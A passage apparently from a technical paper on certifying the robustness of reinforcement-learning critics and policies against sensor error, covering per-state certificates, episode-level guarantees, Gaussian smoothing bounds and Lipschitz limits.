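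The certificate still applies when a robot has only the sensor reading ŝ and not its true state s. If the estimate is positive everywhere within ε of ŝ, and the sensor error is no larger than ε, the estimate is also positive at s. The critic would therefore have given the same sign with a perfect sensor, but that sign could still be wrong. A critic that outputs +1 for every state would be certified for every input and every ε. The CQL critic in the roundabout experiment, whose values hardly responded to new combinations of vehicles, might also be certified easily on the inputs where it was wrong.

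When a policy chooses from a fixed set of actions, certificates for single states can add up to a guarantee for a whole episode. Suppose the agent runs once without perturbations, and its choice is certified at every state it visits. No permitted perturbation can change its first action, so a perturbed run reaches the same second state, and the same argument applies at each step until the end. The perturbed episode therefore earns the same reward, provided that any chance events also stay the same. This argument rarely works for motor commands, because a certificate usually leaves a small range of possible forces, and the resulting deviations can grow from step to step.

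Averaging an estimate over Gaussian noise in the input is another way to limit how sharply it changes. If the original estimate always lies within a range of width R and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the slope of the average is at most about 0.4 · R/σ in any direction. For a safety value between −1 and 1 and σ = 0.1, this limit is 8. A margin of 0.5 then protects against any input change with a Euclidean length of up to 0.063, such as errors of 0.015 in each of 17 coordinates at once. For an ordinary value between −100 and 100, the same margin protects against errors only a hundredth as large. The limit holds for the exact average, but an average over samples gives it only with high probability.

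A limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, such as the one Wu and colleagues use for imitation policies, applies to every input, including states far from the data. To guarantee that a critic's estimate keeps its sign with a margin of 0.5 and input errors of 0.05, the constant must be below 10. With a constant of 10, the estimate can fall from +5 to −0.2 only over a distance of at least 0.52. If that slope is centred on an abrupt drop in the true value, the estimate stays positive until 0.24 past the drop, and the wrong estimates along the slope still satisfy the Lipschitz limit.
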